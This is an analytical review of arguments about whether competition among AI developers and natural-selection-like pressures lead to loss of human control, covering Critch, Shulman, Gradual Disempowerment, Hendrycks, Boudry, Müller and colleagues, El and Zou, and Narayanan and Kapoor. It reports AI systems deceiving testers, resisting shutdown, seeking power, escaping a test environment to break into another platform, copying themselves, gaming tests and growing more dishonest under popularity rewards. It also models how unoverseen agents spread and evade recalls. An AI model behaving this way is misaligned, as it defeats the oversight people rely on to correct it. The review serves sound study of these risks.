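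Critch and Kosoy disagreed less about remedies than the length of their exchange suggests. Critch said that the problem was a failure to cooperate on alignment, and that solving it would take skill at both cooperation and alignment. He expected companies to make AI reliable enough for their own purposes without much outside help, so he wanted new researchers to work on bargaining between companies and between countries. Kosoy suspected that solving alignment would make bargaining easier, because aligned AI systems could help design better ways to cooperate.

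### Advisers who tell the truth

Carl Shulman objected that the leaders in Critch's world seem to know too little. If alignment works well enough that a government's own AI will not lie about the approaching extermination of humanity, then superintelligent advisers will tell the leaders of the United States and China that they and everyone else in their countries will die. By Shulman's figures, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion a year and China over $14 trillion, out of a world total above $130 trillion, and the AI and computing industries were even more concentrated. A handful of governments could therefore force a slowdown and still stay ahead of everyone else.

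Shulman argued that governments like these have regulated companies and invaded small countries for much weaker reasons, and have so far avoided destroying one another with nuclear weapons. He compared their position to that of nuclear powers that want to survive, and contrasted it with climate policy, where the harm falls largely on other people and on the future. He acknowledged that his argument would be weaker if AI let small firms or small countries match the great powers before anyone could stop them. Shulman later discussed trustworthy AI advisers at length in an interview with 80,000 Hours, including how they might have helped governments avoid the COVID-19 pandemic.

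The argument holds even if leaders are neither wise nor generous, as long as they want to live, ask the right questions, believe the answers and reach an agreement in time. Shulman granted that the United States and China might knowingly take enormous risks even with aligned advisers, though he thought they probably wouldn't. He saw competition as the main reason anyone would give badly aligned systems enough freedom to cause a catastrophe, and thought reasonably good alignment would remove most of the risk.

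Critch asked Shulman for a probability and gave his own estimates. He put at least a 10% chance on two or more cultures gradually giving up control of their technology this century until humanity dies out against its will, and at most about 3% on a single power taking over the world. He said both figures had fallen considerably over the previous three years because computer scientists had become more willing to discuss bad outcomes and governments were pressing to regulate the industry.

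These numbers show that Critch worried more about many actors than about one, but they are not an estimate of the risk from competition if every AI were aligned. Shulman pointed out that a rebellion by software from several companies would also involve more than one actor, and he considered such a rebellion a substantial possibility. A developer might skip alignment work and release rogue systems that outcompete aligned ones. Someone could therefore accept Critch's 10% and still believe that nearly all of it depends on misaligned AI.

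### Flash War

War illustrates Critch's view better than commerce does. In the original "Flash War", two countries each build AI to monitor the other's weapons. To deter an attack, each sets its system to retaliate with full force if it detects one. One day a system malfunctions, and the resulting war kills everyone. In a second version, people read the system's output and give the order themselves, but they have public instructions to retaliate, so the result is the same. Better detectors would make the accident less likely, but both sides would still rely on threats of annihilation, which is the underlying danger.

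A commenter adapted the story to answer Shulman. In this variant, everyone involved, human or machine, tries to do the right thing by their own side. The military systems are mostly aligned, but they are much worse at strategy than their leaders believe. They recommend commitments to retaliate at the slightest provocation, explain these commitments openly, and sincerely advise that they are safe. When something triggers the commitments, the fighting moves too fast for the leaders to intervene, or the leaders decide that their best chance is to leave the machines in charge. The fighting continues until humanity is extinct or cannot recover.

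Shulman found it implausible that leaders would hand over such decisions completely and irreversibly to systems so bad at making them. An AI able to run a war should also be able to forecast how the war might go. The commenter replied that leaders might see AI outperform people in many other fields and assume it would here too, that competition might lead them to skip the tests that would show otherwise, and that armies have trusted overconfident bureaucracies before.

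Of the stories in the exchange, Flash War best shows how disaster could happen with AI that serves its owners. Even in this story, disaster requires both competition and a serious mistake about what the systems can do. The war must also be so bad that people never regain control, and a war could be terrible without coming close to that. Critch told Flash War as a fast story and noted that a slower war would leave more chances to make peace, although two sides that kept building autonomous weapons could still wear each other down until no one was left.

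### Institutions that no longer need people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) develops the view further. It starts with why economies, states and cultures currently serve people fairly well, which the production web leaves in the background. The paper argues that this is partly because people steer these institutions on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and partly because the institutions cannot function without human work and thought. The second reason is easy to overlook, since no one has ever lived in a society where it did not apply. Even the cruellest regimes of the past depended on people, and would eventually collapse if they failed to meet basic needs.

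In the economy, for example, farmers, shippers and baristas provide a cup of coffee mostly to earn a living, and customers can pay for it because they have earned money too. Consumer spending makes up around 70% of output in the United States, and according to the paper's figures, workers have received about 60% of output for over a century. If AI did the work more cheaply, people would lose their wages and, with them, much of their influence over what the economy produces.

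Competition drives the change. Companies that insist on strict human oversight fall behind those that let AI decide. Investors favour businesses built on AI, because anyone with enough computing power can copy a trained system, while a human expert takes years to train. Workers and employers stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes replacement more likely. In the milder outcome, people remain comfortable, perhaps through investments or a basic income, but most economic activity comes to serve purposes that have nothing to do with them. In the harsher outcome, AI systems outbid people for land, energy and raw materials until people struggle to afford necessities, even though the economy looks rich.

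A government that is funded by taxes on AI profits has little incentive to give its citizens a say, because it no longer needs their labour. Politicians might rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what the existing law is. AI would also compete with people as artists and companions. Until now, a culture that stopped its members from working or staying alive would have died out with them, but AI could keep such a culture going without them.

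According to the paper, nobody would stop this, because each institution can weaken the others. Voters might want the state to protect human jobs, but companies that profit from replacing people can use the money to influence policy and public opinion, and so become richer still. AI could also give governments far more power over what people believe, which would make it harder for citizens to organise. Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning individual AI systems with their designers' intentions is not enough, and that no one has a concrete and plausible plan for preventing the outcome.

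This account explains better than the production web how people might fail to act, because the danger never becomes obvious. But it still relies partly on misaligned AI. Kulveit and colleagues, citing Christiano, argue that people could not supervise the new workforce because AI labour will be too fast, large and complex to oversee. If the AI workers were honest and wanted what their owners wanted, their owners would have much less need to oversee them.

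### Would everyone lose power, or only most people?

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique written after a couple of days' work on the paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, argues that the paper's most convincing scenarios either depend on misalignment or leave a small number of people in charge. If human wages disappear, the income goes to the owners of the machines, who are human by default. Their AI can invest for them without supervision, so competition does not force them to give their property away. If AI systems earn their own wages, governments could tax those wages heavily and pass the money on to people.

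The critic therefore replied to the concern about culture that people with money will still decide what sells, even if AI produces most of what people watch and read. Some people will fall for products that exploit their weaknesses, as they do now, but others will see them do badly and copy those who are doing well. The critic did not consider this conclusive, and accepted that very hostile cultures could develop if people had already lost their wealth and legal protection.

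A few dozen people run the leading governments and AI companies. The critic doubted that they would compete so fiercely that they lost power themselves, when truthful AI could tell them what was about to happen. The critic could find no concrete account of how this would happen to Donald Trump, Xi Jinping or the head of an AI laboratory. Scenarios in which everyone loses power despite aligned AI seemed to the critic about ten times less likely than either a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

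The objection about concentrated power is a strong argument against the claim that competition is enough. A world in which a few hundred people owned everything could be dreadful for everyone else, and it might last. But humans would still decide what happened, so it would not be a permanent loss of human control. The paper's mechanisms, in which money buys influence and influence brings more money, also fit a small ruling group better than a world with no human rulers.

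One reply to the critic and to Shulman is that people can know about a danger and still do too little, as Garfinkel said of climate change. If voters and companies had reasons to ignore an adviser that is always right, it would be in a similar position to climate scientists. The comparison is fair for a slow loss of influence, which hurts different people at different times and makes some of them rich. It fits less well as catastrophe approaches, because the people in power would then be in danger themselves.

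The critic also tried to build the best version of the argument and found it more persuasive than expected. In this version, there are about 20 leading AI companies, several rival blocs of countries and hundreds of firms that adapt AI for customers. Many users come to prefer AI that flatters them and plays down long-term risks. They begin to think it only fair for AI systems to pursue some aims of their own, and they take warnings as an attack on their status. People who insist on truthful AI keep some wealth for a while, but they start fewer AI companies, and their share of the world shrinks.

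The AI systems in this version don't seek power but aren't fully aligned, and competition among sellers keeps them that way. The critic doubted that this halfway state would last, because millions of superintelligent systems would work on alignment for years. If they were aligned well enough to make some progress, each advance would help with the next. If they made little progress, they might be sabotaging the work while pretending to be aligned, and the danger would then be AI that seeks power. Or they might have no motive to help. The critic thought people would probably notice that, though the halfway state might still persist. The critic also allowed that people might know how to make AI truthful and choose not to.

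Jedlička makes a different objection, that Kulveit and colleagues take uninterrupted technological progress for granted. AI has kept improving quickly since they wrote, so the assumption has held so far, but their scenario requires progress to continue through whatever political turmoil mass unemployment would cause.

Nobody has measured how strong these pressures would be compared with the wealth, legal authority and truthful advice that people could use to resist them. One reader proposed a version of this comparison in response to a 2025 post by GideonF, who was studying permanent disempowerment with four of the paper's authors as mentors. The reader suggested working out how many AI agents, and how much variation in their alignment, would tip a society from stable human influence into runaway disempowerment.

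## The view that selection makes AI systems selfish

Critch's automated companies abandon their owners partly because of the objectives his story gives them. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, offers a general reason why AI systems might end up with such objectives. He argues that competition between companies and between armies will act on AI much as natural selection acts on animals, so the systems that spread furthest will tend to be selfish.

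In Christiano's scenarios, developers can't make AI share their goals, and competition pushes them to proceed anyway. Hendrycks allows that some developers may build AI that puts people first, but he argues that others will build less altruistic systems, which will outcompete it. Because competition itself produces the misalignment, he doesn't have to assume that alignment is technically hard. He does have to assume that altruism is a disadvantage, because selection can't favour selfish systems over altruistic ones that do equally well.

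### Lewontin's three conditions

In 1970 the evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin set out what a population needs in order to evolve by natural selection. In Hendrycks's version there are three conditions:

1. *Variation*: individuals differ in their traits.
2. *Retention*: later individuals tend to resemble earlier ones.
3. *Differential fitness*: some variants spread faster than others.

None of these is specific to genes, or even to living things. Hendrycks gives web browsers as one example from outside biology. Chrome gained users by adding features they liked, while Internet Explorer lost users even though Microsoft had made it hard to remove. Microsoft now builds its own browser on the technology behind Chrome.

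AI systems vary because companies, armies and individuals adapt them for different purposes. Developers copy and adjust earlier systems, and even when they train a new one from scratch, they reuse designs, data and training methods that worked before. This is enough for retention, which doesn't require anything like parents and offspring. *A niche construction-based approach to evolution by natural selection without reproduction* uses simulations relevant to the origin of life to support the more general point that a population can evolve by natural selection even if its members never reproduce. Finally, people adopt and imitate some AI systems more than others, so fitness differs.

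The conditions for selection are easy to meet. Hendrycks also applies them to languages, musical genres and car designs, and he doesn't claim that everything that evolves is dangerous. Once the conditions hold, he writes, the remaining question is how intense the selection is, which depends on how quickly AI systems adapt, how many different ones there are and how fiercely their owners compete. But the direction of selection matters at least as much. When drivers prefer safer cars, for example, the differences in fitness favor safety.

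### Selfish without meaning to be

Hendrycks calls a system selfish if its behaviour helps to spread its own information, such as its code or design, often at the expense of others. The system doesn't have to want anything. The lancet liver fluke, a parasite of cattle, makes an infected ant climb a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. Lions often kill cubs fathered by other males, because the mother will then mate again sooner. Neither animal needs to understand how this spreads its genes. An AI that takes over a person's job can likewise count as selfish even if it doesn't know what a person is.

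An AI also counts as selfish if it is so charming that users protest when its maker tries to retire it, or if it helps developers build better AI that is harder to understand. This definition is so broad that selection will almost certainly favour some selfish AI, but much of the behaviour it covers is compatible with human control. For example, people can still turn off a program that puts translators out of work. Selection would lead to catastrophe only if it favoured more specific traits, such as deceiving people, resisting shutdown and gathering power.

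Hendrycks gives reasons why selection could favour deception, self-preservation and power-seeking. An AI that only appears useful may spread as well as one that really is, if its owners can't tell the difference. People are less likely to switch off a system that their business depends on. And an AI that gains money and influence will often be better at whatever its owner asked for, which gives the owner a reason to keep it. He adds in an appendix that power-seeking and self-preservation can reduce fitness, so selection won't favour them in every situation.

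His clearest example concerns the limits that companies set on their AIs. One company tells its AI never to break the law, and a less responsible company tells its AI only to avoid getting caught. The second AI has all the options the first has, plus illegal ones. It may rarely use them, but it will do better whenever breaking the law helps and nobody notices. The second company then grows faster, and others copy its AI.

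This reasoning works only if the extra options have no drawbacks. A supplier might offer better terms to a company whose AI can't cheat, and customers who discover a fraud might leave. Fines can exceed profits, although Hendrycks points out that an AI could compare the two and break the law only when it expects to gain. Weaker constraints are therefore an advantage where misconduct is hard to detect or the penalties are small, but they can be a disadvantage elsewhere.

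Hendrycks expects oversight to decline much as it does in Critch's story of the automated chief executive. After months without needing to correct an AI's work, people stop the checks to save money and start giving vaguer instructions. To carry these out, the AI may need bank accounts, authority over other AI systems and the power to hire and fire.

He thinks this has been happening for some time. Engineers could inspect the rules that Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, used to beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. Later systems learned for themselves and played much better, but their developers understood them less well. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance. It is weaker evidence that competition makes them do so, since a laboratory with no rivals would probably also have preferred the better method. It is weaker still as evidence that selection makes AI systems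 selfish.

Natural selection can also produce cooperation. Vampire bats, for example, feed group members that found no blood that night. Hendrycks argues that the mechanisms usually used to explain such behaviour would lead AI systems to help one another but not people. An animal may help another that can return the favour, but people would eventually have little to offer AI systems. Animals also help their relatives, and AI systems resemble each other far more than they resemble people. Cooperative groups can outcompete less cooperative ones, but a group made up only of AI systems might outcompete one that includes slower humans.

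Hendrycks argues that a tendency for AI systems to become more moral as they become more intelligent would protect people only if reason can discover moral truths, those truths are good for humans, and AI systems choose to act on them. He thinks each is possible but doesn't want to bet humanity on all three. However, while people still decide which AI systems to run, the systems don't have to become kind by themselves, because even a selfish one may spread best by serving people well. Hendrycks accepts that reciprocity makes sense for as long as humans can benefit AI.

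### The Price equation

Hendrycks refers to the Price equation, which George Price published in 1970, as the formal basis for the three conditions. It gives the change in a population's average for any trait from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

- z is the amount of the trait that an individual has, and Δz̄ is the change in the population's average.
- w is an individual's fitness, the number of copies it leaves in the next generation, and w̄ is the average fitness.
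- Cov(w, z) is the covariance between fitness and the trait. It is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and negative if they leave fewer.
- Δz is the difference between an individual and its copies. E(w × Δz) is the average of this difference after multiplying it by each individual's fitness.

The first term on the right-hand side measures selection. It is zero if individuals don't vary or if their fitness doesn't differ. The second term measures change during copying, including accidental errors and deliberate redesign. If copies bear little resemblance to their originals, this change can cancel out the effect of selection, which is why retention matters.

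Suppose that the trait is freedom from human oversight, so z is 1 for an AI agent that nobody oversees and 0 for one that somebody does. Agents without oversight spread 1.1 times as fast as the others and start as 1% of the population. If copies are always like their originals, the second half of the equation is zero. Writing p for the share of agents without oversight, the rest becomes:

Δp = 0.1 × p × (1 − p) ÷ (1 + 0.1 × p)

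In the first generation, the share of agents without oversight rises only from 1% to about 1.1%. But the ratio of unoverseen to overseen agents grows by 10% every generation, so agents without oversight make up half of all agents after about 49 generations and 99% after about 97.

Now suppose a regulator orders recalls that remove one in eight of the unoverseen agents in each generation. Their relative fitness is then 1.1 × 7/8, or about 0.96, so they decline to about 0.15% of the population after 49 generations. Their share would hold steady if recalls removed one in eleven. If recalls removed one in twelve, the unoverseen agents would still grow to over half the population, but only after about 550 generations.

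People could also intervene when agents are copied. If developers restored oversight to 5% of the new copies of agents that lack it, and nobody recalled any agents, the share without oversight would rise to about 45% and stay there. If they restored it to 12.5% of those copies, the share would shrink towards zero.

These figures are invented, but they show what Hendrycks would need to establish. A small advantage is enough if nothing opposes it, but a modest penalty can reverse it, so the outcome depends on who sets fitness. It also depends on how long a generation lasts. If developers release a new model every four months, 49 generations take more than 16 years, longer than many slow takeoffs. If agents copy one another's instructions and permissions every day, 49 generations take seven weeks. Hendrycks thinks AI generations could eventually pass in minutes, which is plausible for instructions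 but much less so for large models that take months to train.

### Who does the selecting

The economist Tyler Cowen thought that Hendrycks should have built a model. In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, a post on the blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen noted that evolutionary biology and economics have many such models, and asked how Hendrycks could put the probability of doom above 80% without one.

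Cowen wanted any such model to assume that, at least early on, people will copy and recommend AI systems that please them. Few employers look for ruthless assistants, and he didn't see why they would want ruthless AI. He also wanted the model to assume that people can use contracts that reward an AI for results, as they do with employees they can't watch all the time. If the AI doesn't mind risk, such a contract might get it to do exactly what its owner wants. If it dislikes risk, it will shirk somewhat but still do a fair amount of work. If it shirks completely, people may stop investing in it.

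In terms of the Price equation, Cowen's first assumption means that an AI's fitness rises with how much it pleases people. Hendrycks agrees that usefulness helps a system spread, but warns that people may reward flattery and false answers that match their own mistakes. So how much an AI pleases people is a good guide to its safety only if they can judge what they are getting. The second assumption requires the AI to want something that people can give or withhold. Cowen claimed only that both assumptions would hold for a while, but in a slow takeoff that period is also when people have the best chance of correcting mistakes.

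Hendrycks anticipated part of this objection. Developers could use artificial selection on AI, as breeders do when they choose which animals will have young. He replies that competition limits what developers can choose. If they pick whatever keeps them competitive, he thinks one could just as well call the process natural selection, and on that view it already drives nearly all industrial AI development. He also expects intervention to become harder once people depend on the systems.

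He is right that developers don't choose freely, but this doesn't establish which traits they will choose, and calling the process natural doesn't make it more likely to produce deception or a drive for power. A company under intense pressure to please cautious customers would select for caution.

The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich develop this objection in *The Selfish Machine?*. They accept that AI development meets Lewontin's conditions but regard them as a bare minimum. They borrow the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's idea of "Darwinian spaces", which is a way to describe how Darwinian an evolving population is in several respects. These include how faithfully individuals copy themselves, how smoothly fitness changes as traits change, and how far success depends on an individual's own characteristics rather than luck. Most computer viruses, for example, copy themselves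 but don't mutate, so they are only marginally Darwinian.

AI development differs from typical natural selection in several ways. Most animals inherit traits only from their parents and usually change in small steps, but developers borrow ideas from competitors and can redesign a system from scratch. Boudry and Friederich think the most important difference is that engineers have some idea of what a change will do before they make it. They argue that as intelligent planning directs more of the process, there is less reason to expect the selfishness that blind selection tends to produce.

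The point about borrowing is only partly reassuring, because borrowing could also spread a dangerous trait faster. Bacteria can acquire genes for antibiotic resistance from different lineages, as Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* notes, and AI might similarly find and use code that helps it survive. The argument about planning is better, but it depends on the planners' aims and on how well they understand their systems.

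Domestication is Boudry and Friederich's main analogy. In *Will Humanity Be Subjugated by Superintelligent AIs?*, published by Human Progress, Boudry explains that an animal is domesticated if people control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes and regains its autonomy. House cats are only partly domesticated, since most roam and choose their own mates. Dogs have become less aggressive because people kill those that attack humans, or at least don't let them breed. AI could become docile in the same way, since buyers and regulators want obedient systems.

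Boudry also observes that people have bred some dogs to be aggressive towards other animals. The traits that domestication produces depend on the breeder, and a company might want an AI that obeys its managers and is ruthless towards everyone else. The domestication analogy is a strong reply to the claim that competition must make AI disobedient, but it doesn't show that competition will make AI safe for outsiders.

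Boudry and Friederich agree with Hendrycks about one case, in which superintelligent AI systems go feral and reproduce without human supervision. Those best at surviving and eliminating competitors would then spread, which would be gravely dangerous. A reader of one of Boudry's essays pointed out that feral dogs keep much of the friendliness that people bred into their ancestors. Escaped AI might also stay docile for a time, though perhaps not for long if its generations were very short.

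### Breeders and ecosystems

*Evolvable AI*, a paper published in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences (PNAS) in April 2026, took the argument further. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, wrote it with Luc Steels, who founded an AI laboratory in Brussels, and the theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry. They distinguish "breeder" scenarios, where people control reproduction and decide what counts as success, from "ecosystem" scenarios, where selection arises in an open environment and people lose control. This closely matches the distinction between domesticated and feral AI.

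The evidence about ecosystems offered for this view includes experiments such as Tierra, in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time. Over many generations without human direction, such experiments produce parasites, parasites of those parasites, and deception. This is good evidence that blind selection can make even simple software selfish. But Tierra's programs ran in a closed environment and didn't have to satisfy customers, so they don't show how AI products will evolve.

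Müller, Steels and Szathmáry doubt that people can remain in charge as breeders. Farmers have mostly selected animals and plants for traits that have little to do with control, such as the taste of milk, whereas developers select AI for cognitive ability, which might help it deceive them or escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an account of the paper from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, adds that harm doesn't require superior intelligence, since the rabies virus manipulates mammals with no intelligence.

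They also argue that imperfect control selects for escape, just as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. In the worked example, recalling one in eight unoverseen agents makes their numbers fall. But if a few can hide from the recalls, those few still have a fitness of 1.1, so they keep spreading while the others disappear. The three scientists therefore want people to keep complete and centralised control over AI reproduction. That standard is demanding, and judging by the example, finding and recalling the hidden agents quickly enough would also work.

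Boudry responded in *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), and then in a shorter commentary in PNAS. He doubted that selecting for ability would make AI harder to control, because chess programs have become far better than any human player without becoming harder to control. But a chess program can only play chess, while an AI that can write software and use the internet has more ways to escape if something leads it to try.

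They also disagreed about how close current research comes to an ecosystem. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry pointed to the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps an archive of coding agents, uses a language model to produce new versions of them, and tests the results. Boudry replied that people set the tests, which include fixing software bugs, and that success on those tests largely decides which agents produce successors. He is right that this is breeding, but the breeders could still get something they didn't intend if an agent found a way to pass the tests without doing the work.

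Another disagreement was about who the breeders are. Many developers publish their models' weights, the learned numbers that determine how a model behaves, so anyone can copy and change them. A developer might select for docility, but a social media platform could then select for the ability to hold attention, and a criminal for skill at hacking. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry thought this looked more like an ecosystem than a farm. Boudry answered that thousands of people bred dogs without any central plan, and that their different tastes made dogs less likely to all turn out the same. He accepted that criminals might breed harmful AI, but attributed the harm to the criminals' intentions rather than to blind evolution.

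This does show that selection by many people isn't blind. But harm that people intend can still be catastrophic, and competition can lead many people to select for the same traits. Sellers of different products all want more sales, so if a certain kind of dishonesty increases sales, many of them may select for it without discussing it or even noticing.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, invoked the precautionary principle that a lack of scientific certainty doesn't justify delay when the possible damage is serious or irreversible. They also argued that people will have to judge complex AI by its behaviour, and that behavioural tests can miss rare but catastrophic failures. As evidence that the threat might be close, they cited experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instruction, or broke into other computers and made unauthorised copies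 of themselves there. They said this copying wasn't yet a result of evolution but could make an ecosystem possible.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied that precaution has downsides too, citing opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged the use of dirtier fuels. He accepted that people would have to judge AI by its behaviour, but noted that dog breeders did the same for thousands of years without understanding genetics. The comparison isn't very reassuring, because a breeder's rare mistake might be a dog that bites someone, whereas Müller and his colleagues worry about mistakes from which society couldn't recover.

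Boudry also thinks that AI deception differs from deception in nature. A moth's false markings help its genes to spread, but he says nothing about a language model's future depends on whether it fools anyone. In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) similarly argues that language models lack the drives for self-preservation and dominance that evolution gave to living things. That may be true of their motives, but Hendrycks's argument depends only on behaviour. If developers build on models that do well in tests, a model that fooled the testers could have more successors than an honest one. Boudry says elsewhere that developers retrain models when they notice deception, but this would select only against the deception they notice.

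A reader objected to Boudry's essay by citing a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The reader saw this as a form of self-preservation and replication. METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, concluded that the agents' main motive seemed to be learning how the test was scored. The incident shows that agents can escape human control, which is one step towards going feral, but not that they pass on traits to later generations that then compete to survive.

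More specific criteria would help to separate these cases. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter to PNAS, suggest checking a system for five properties:

- It can copy itself or start new instances without help.
- Its instructions, memories, tools or code persist from one version to the next.
- Something changes them, such as rewriting or further training.
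- Rewards, sales, test scores or the need to avoid detection favour some versions over others.
- It can act on the outside world, for example through a browser or cloud computers.

They would require developers to record the ancestry of powerful agents and forbid agents from acquiring cloud computing or deploying themselves unsupervised. Most commercial agents have several of the five properties, but the first matters most to the disagreement because people who control copying can still stop a lineage.

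By this stage both sides accepted that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions and that blind selection among capable AI systems would be dangerous. Boudry also supported a ban on releasing self-replicating agents and thought some AI would probably go feral eventually. Müller and his colleagues didn't claim that any already had. The exchange therefore gives little support to Hendrycks's stronger claim that ordinary market competition already amounts to natural selection for selfishness. It leaves open whether competition will weaken people's control over copying, or lead them to reward the wrong traits while they still have that control.

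Boudry also challenges premise 5 of the catastrophe argument, that the loss would be permanent. He expects feral AI to resemble computer viruses, which have been in an arms race with security software for decades without causing a true catastrophe. Docile AI would help hunt down feral AI, so he thinks only a very fast takeoff could let one rogue system win permanently. This is a good reason to expect that an early outbreak would be survivable. His argument would be weaker if the defenders' AI shared the same flaws, or if people had already given feral systems control of essential services. Müller and his colleagues have a stronger case that an outbreak would be hard to eradicate than that it would end human control.

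### Does success in competition select for misconduct?

El and Zou (2025) tested a small version of the problem in *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title uses "Moloch" as a name for competition that leaves everyone worse off. They had two fairly small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, sell products, campaign for political candidates, and write social media posts about news events. Each model had to work from a factual source, such as a product description, and was instructed to stay truthful.

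For each item, a model wrote two messages. Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, then simulated an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who chose between the two messages. In the simpler form of training, the first model learned to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred. In the other form, it also learned to predict what each member thought of both messages. This meets Lewontin's conditions, because the messages vary, the winners influence later ones, and the audience decides which ones win.

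El and Zou tested the models on 1,024 new items for each task and used GPT-4o to look for misconduct. The table gives the percentage of messages with each problem before and after the second form of training.

| Task and problem | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresenting the product | 0.9 | 1.3 | 2.3 | 2.6 |
| Elections: disinformation | 5.7 | 7.2 | 5.1 | 6.4 |
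| Elections: populist rhetoric | 26.7 | 29.9 | 23.0 | 25.0 |
| Social media: disinformation | 1.7 | 4.8 | 7.8 | 5.5 |
| Social media: encouraging unsafe behaviour | 1.6 | 1.9 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

In one case, a trained model claimed that a watch case was made of silicone, which the product description didn't mention. In another, it changed the reported death toll of a bombing from at least 78 to 80. Across both models and both forms of training, misconduct increased in 18 of 20 comparisons, although nobody had asked for it. Most of the increases were small in absolute terms, and populist rhetoric is not always misconduct.

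Competitive success and dishonesty didn't always rise together. After the second form of training, Llama's social media posts won about 52.4% of contests against its untrained version, yet contained less disinformation. With the simpler training, Qwen's sales pitches won only 50.1% of contests, hardly better than chance, while misrepresentation rose from 0.9% to 1.4%. Some of the dishonesty may therefore be a side effect of the training rather than the reason for the wins. Training another model on messages chosen at random would help to distinguish these explanations.

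The paper's abstract makes the trade-off look neater than it was by pairing a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing. These figures come from different forms of training. The Llama model with the 6.3-point gain misrepresented products about 6% more often than it had before training.

El and Zou also asked people to compare sales pitches from the trained and untrained versions of Llama. People preferred the trained version's pitch in 520 of 925 comparisons, or about 56%, so the gain in persuasiveness wasn't limited to the simulated audience. The trained version's pitches may also have been better in other ways, so this doesn't mean that people preferred the false claims.

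The experiment is a problem for Boudry's suggestion that harm from domesticated AI comes from human intentions. El and Zou controlled the whole process and told the models to be truthful, but dishonesty mostly increased when they rewarded popularity. However, neither model tried to resist shutdown or gain power. The simulated customers also couldn't compare a pitch with the product, return it or warn anyone else, as in the worked example without recalls. A version in which buyers could discover a false claim and avoid the seller next time would better test whether honest systems can win.

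## The view that markets and regulators reward safety

Unlike El and Zou's simulated customers, real ones can punish a seller who misleads them, and a regulator can take a product off the market. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think these pressures usually make neglecting safety a mistake for a company. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, compares AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in charge of them.

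The essay challenges premise 3 of the catastrophe argument, that competition leads people to skimp on safety. Safety can be expensive and still pay for itself, as good brakes do for a carmaker.

### Why neglecting safety might not pay

Narayanan and Kapoor expect poorly controlled AI to make too many mistakes to be worth using. They think a growing share of human work will consist of telling AI systems exactly what to do and checking the results. Companies will always be tempted to let AI do whole jobs without people, but Narayanan and Kapoor expect the risk of not seeing what is going wrong to hold companies back.

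Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo expanded cautiously, published a lot of safety data and had the best safety record. Cruise expanded more aggressively and had a worse record. It lost its licence, and its owner, General Motors, gave up on the business. Uber's self-driving unit was notorious for its lax attitude to safety, and Uber later sold it. Tesla, which critics accuse of using its customers as test drivers, was facing lawsuits and regulatory scrutiny. Narayanan and Kapoor left open how much its attitude to safety would hurt it. They believe that differences in safety helped cause these results.

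Four companies are a small sample, and Waymo also had a very rich parent company. Cruise is still a persuasive example, because losing its licence was a large part of why it fell behind. But a regulator took the licence away, so the example is weaker evidence of what customers would have done on their own.

Narayanan and Kapoor describe races to the bottom on safety as extremely common in history, with examples including American garment factories, meatpackers, steamboats, mines and early aviation. Customers and workers couldn't easily judge how safe a product or workplace was, so companies could leave other people to bear the cost of accidents. The races ended when governments made companies bear those costs through inspections, liability for damage, and labels that showed buyers what they were getting. They write that aviation regulators today have held AI to existing safety standards because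 the regulators can penalise companies that fall short.

Customers may also be paying partly for alignment, since a coding assistant that lies about whether its program works is less useful to them. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, argues that pressure to release new models has given companies strong reasons to build better alignment tools. His example is Petri, an AI agent that holds long, realistic conversations with another model and tries to draw out deception, sabotage, flattery and other bad behaviour. A separate model then scores the result. Jan Leike, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, said this gave his team a measure of alignment that they could work to improve.

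On that measure, misalignment fell sharply during 2025 while models became more capable. Rinehart credits Anthropic, Google and OpenAI with significant progress. He borrows the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky's idea that nobody knows in advance what will make a technology safe, so society has to search for it, and each correction makes the next one easier. Boudry cites the same trend as evidence that companies are domesticating AI successfully.

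The trend shows that scores can improve under fierce competition, but not that competition caused the improvement, since the same companies employ people who would want to work on alignment anyway. Rinehart calls xAI "a different story altogether", which is a problem for his argument unless xAI lost customers as a result, and he doesn't say whether it did. Developers who use a test score as a target may also fix only what the test finds. Rinehart acknowledges there is no guarantee that the trend will continue as models become much more capable.

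The forum post *Want to win the AGI race?* goes further and argues that the winner will need to have solved alignment. With the methods available when the post appeared, a developer of superhuman AI would be unsure until very late whether the system was safe. The post argues that people who ask whether the system will go haywire are unlikely to accept "probably not" as an answer, so the developer couldn't deploy it.

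If people are that cautious, competition would favour whoever has the best evidence of safety. But so far they haven't demanded certainty. Google DeepMind released its Gemini 4 models after concluding that they were "highly unlikely" to cause severe harm, which is more confident than "probably not" but still leaves some risk. Those models are less powerful than the ones the post had in mind, and people may become more demanding as the stakes rise.

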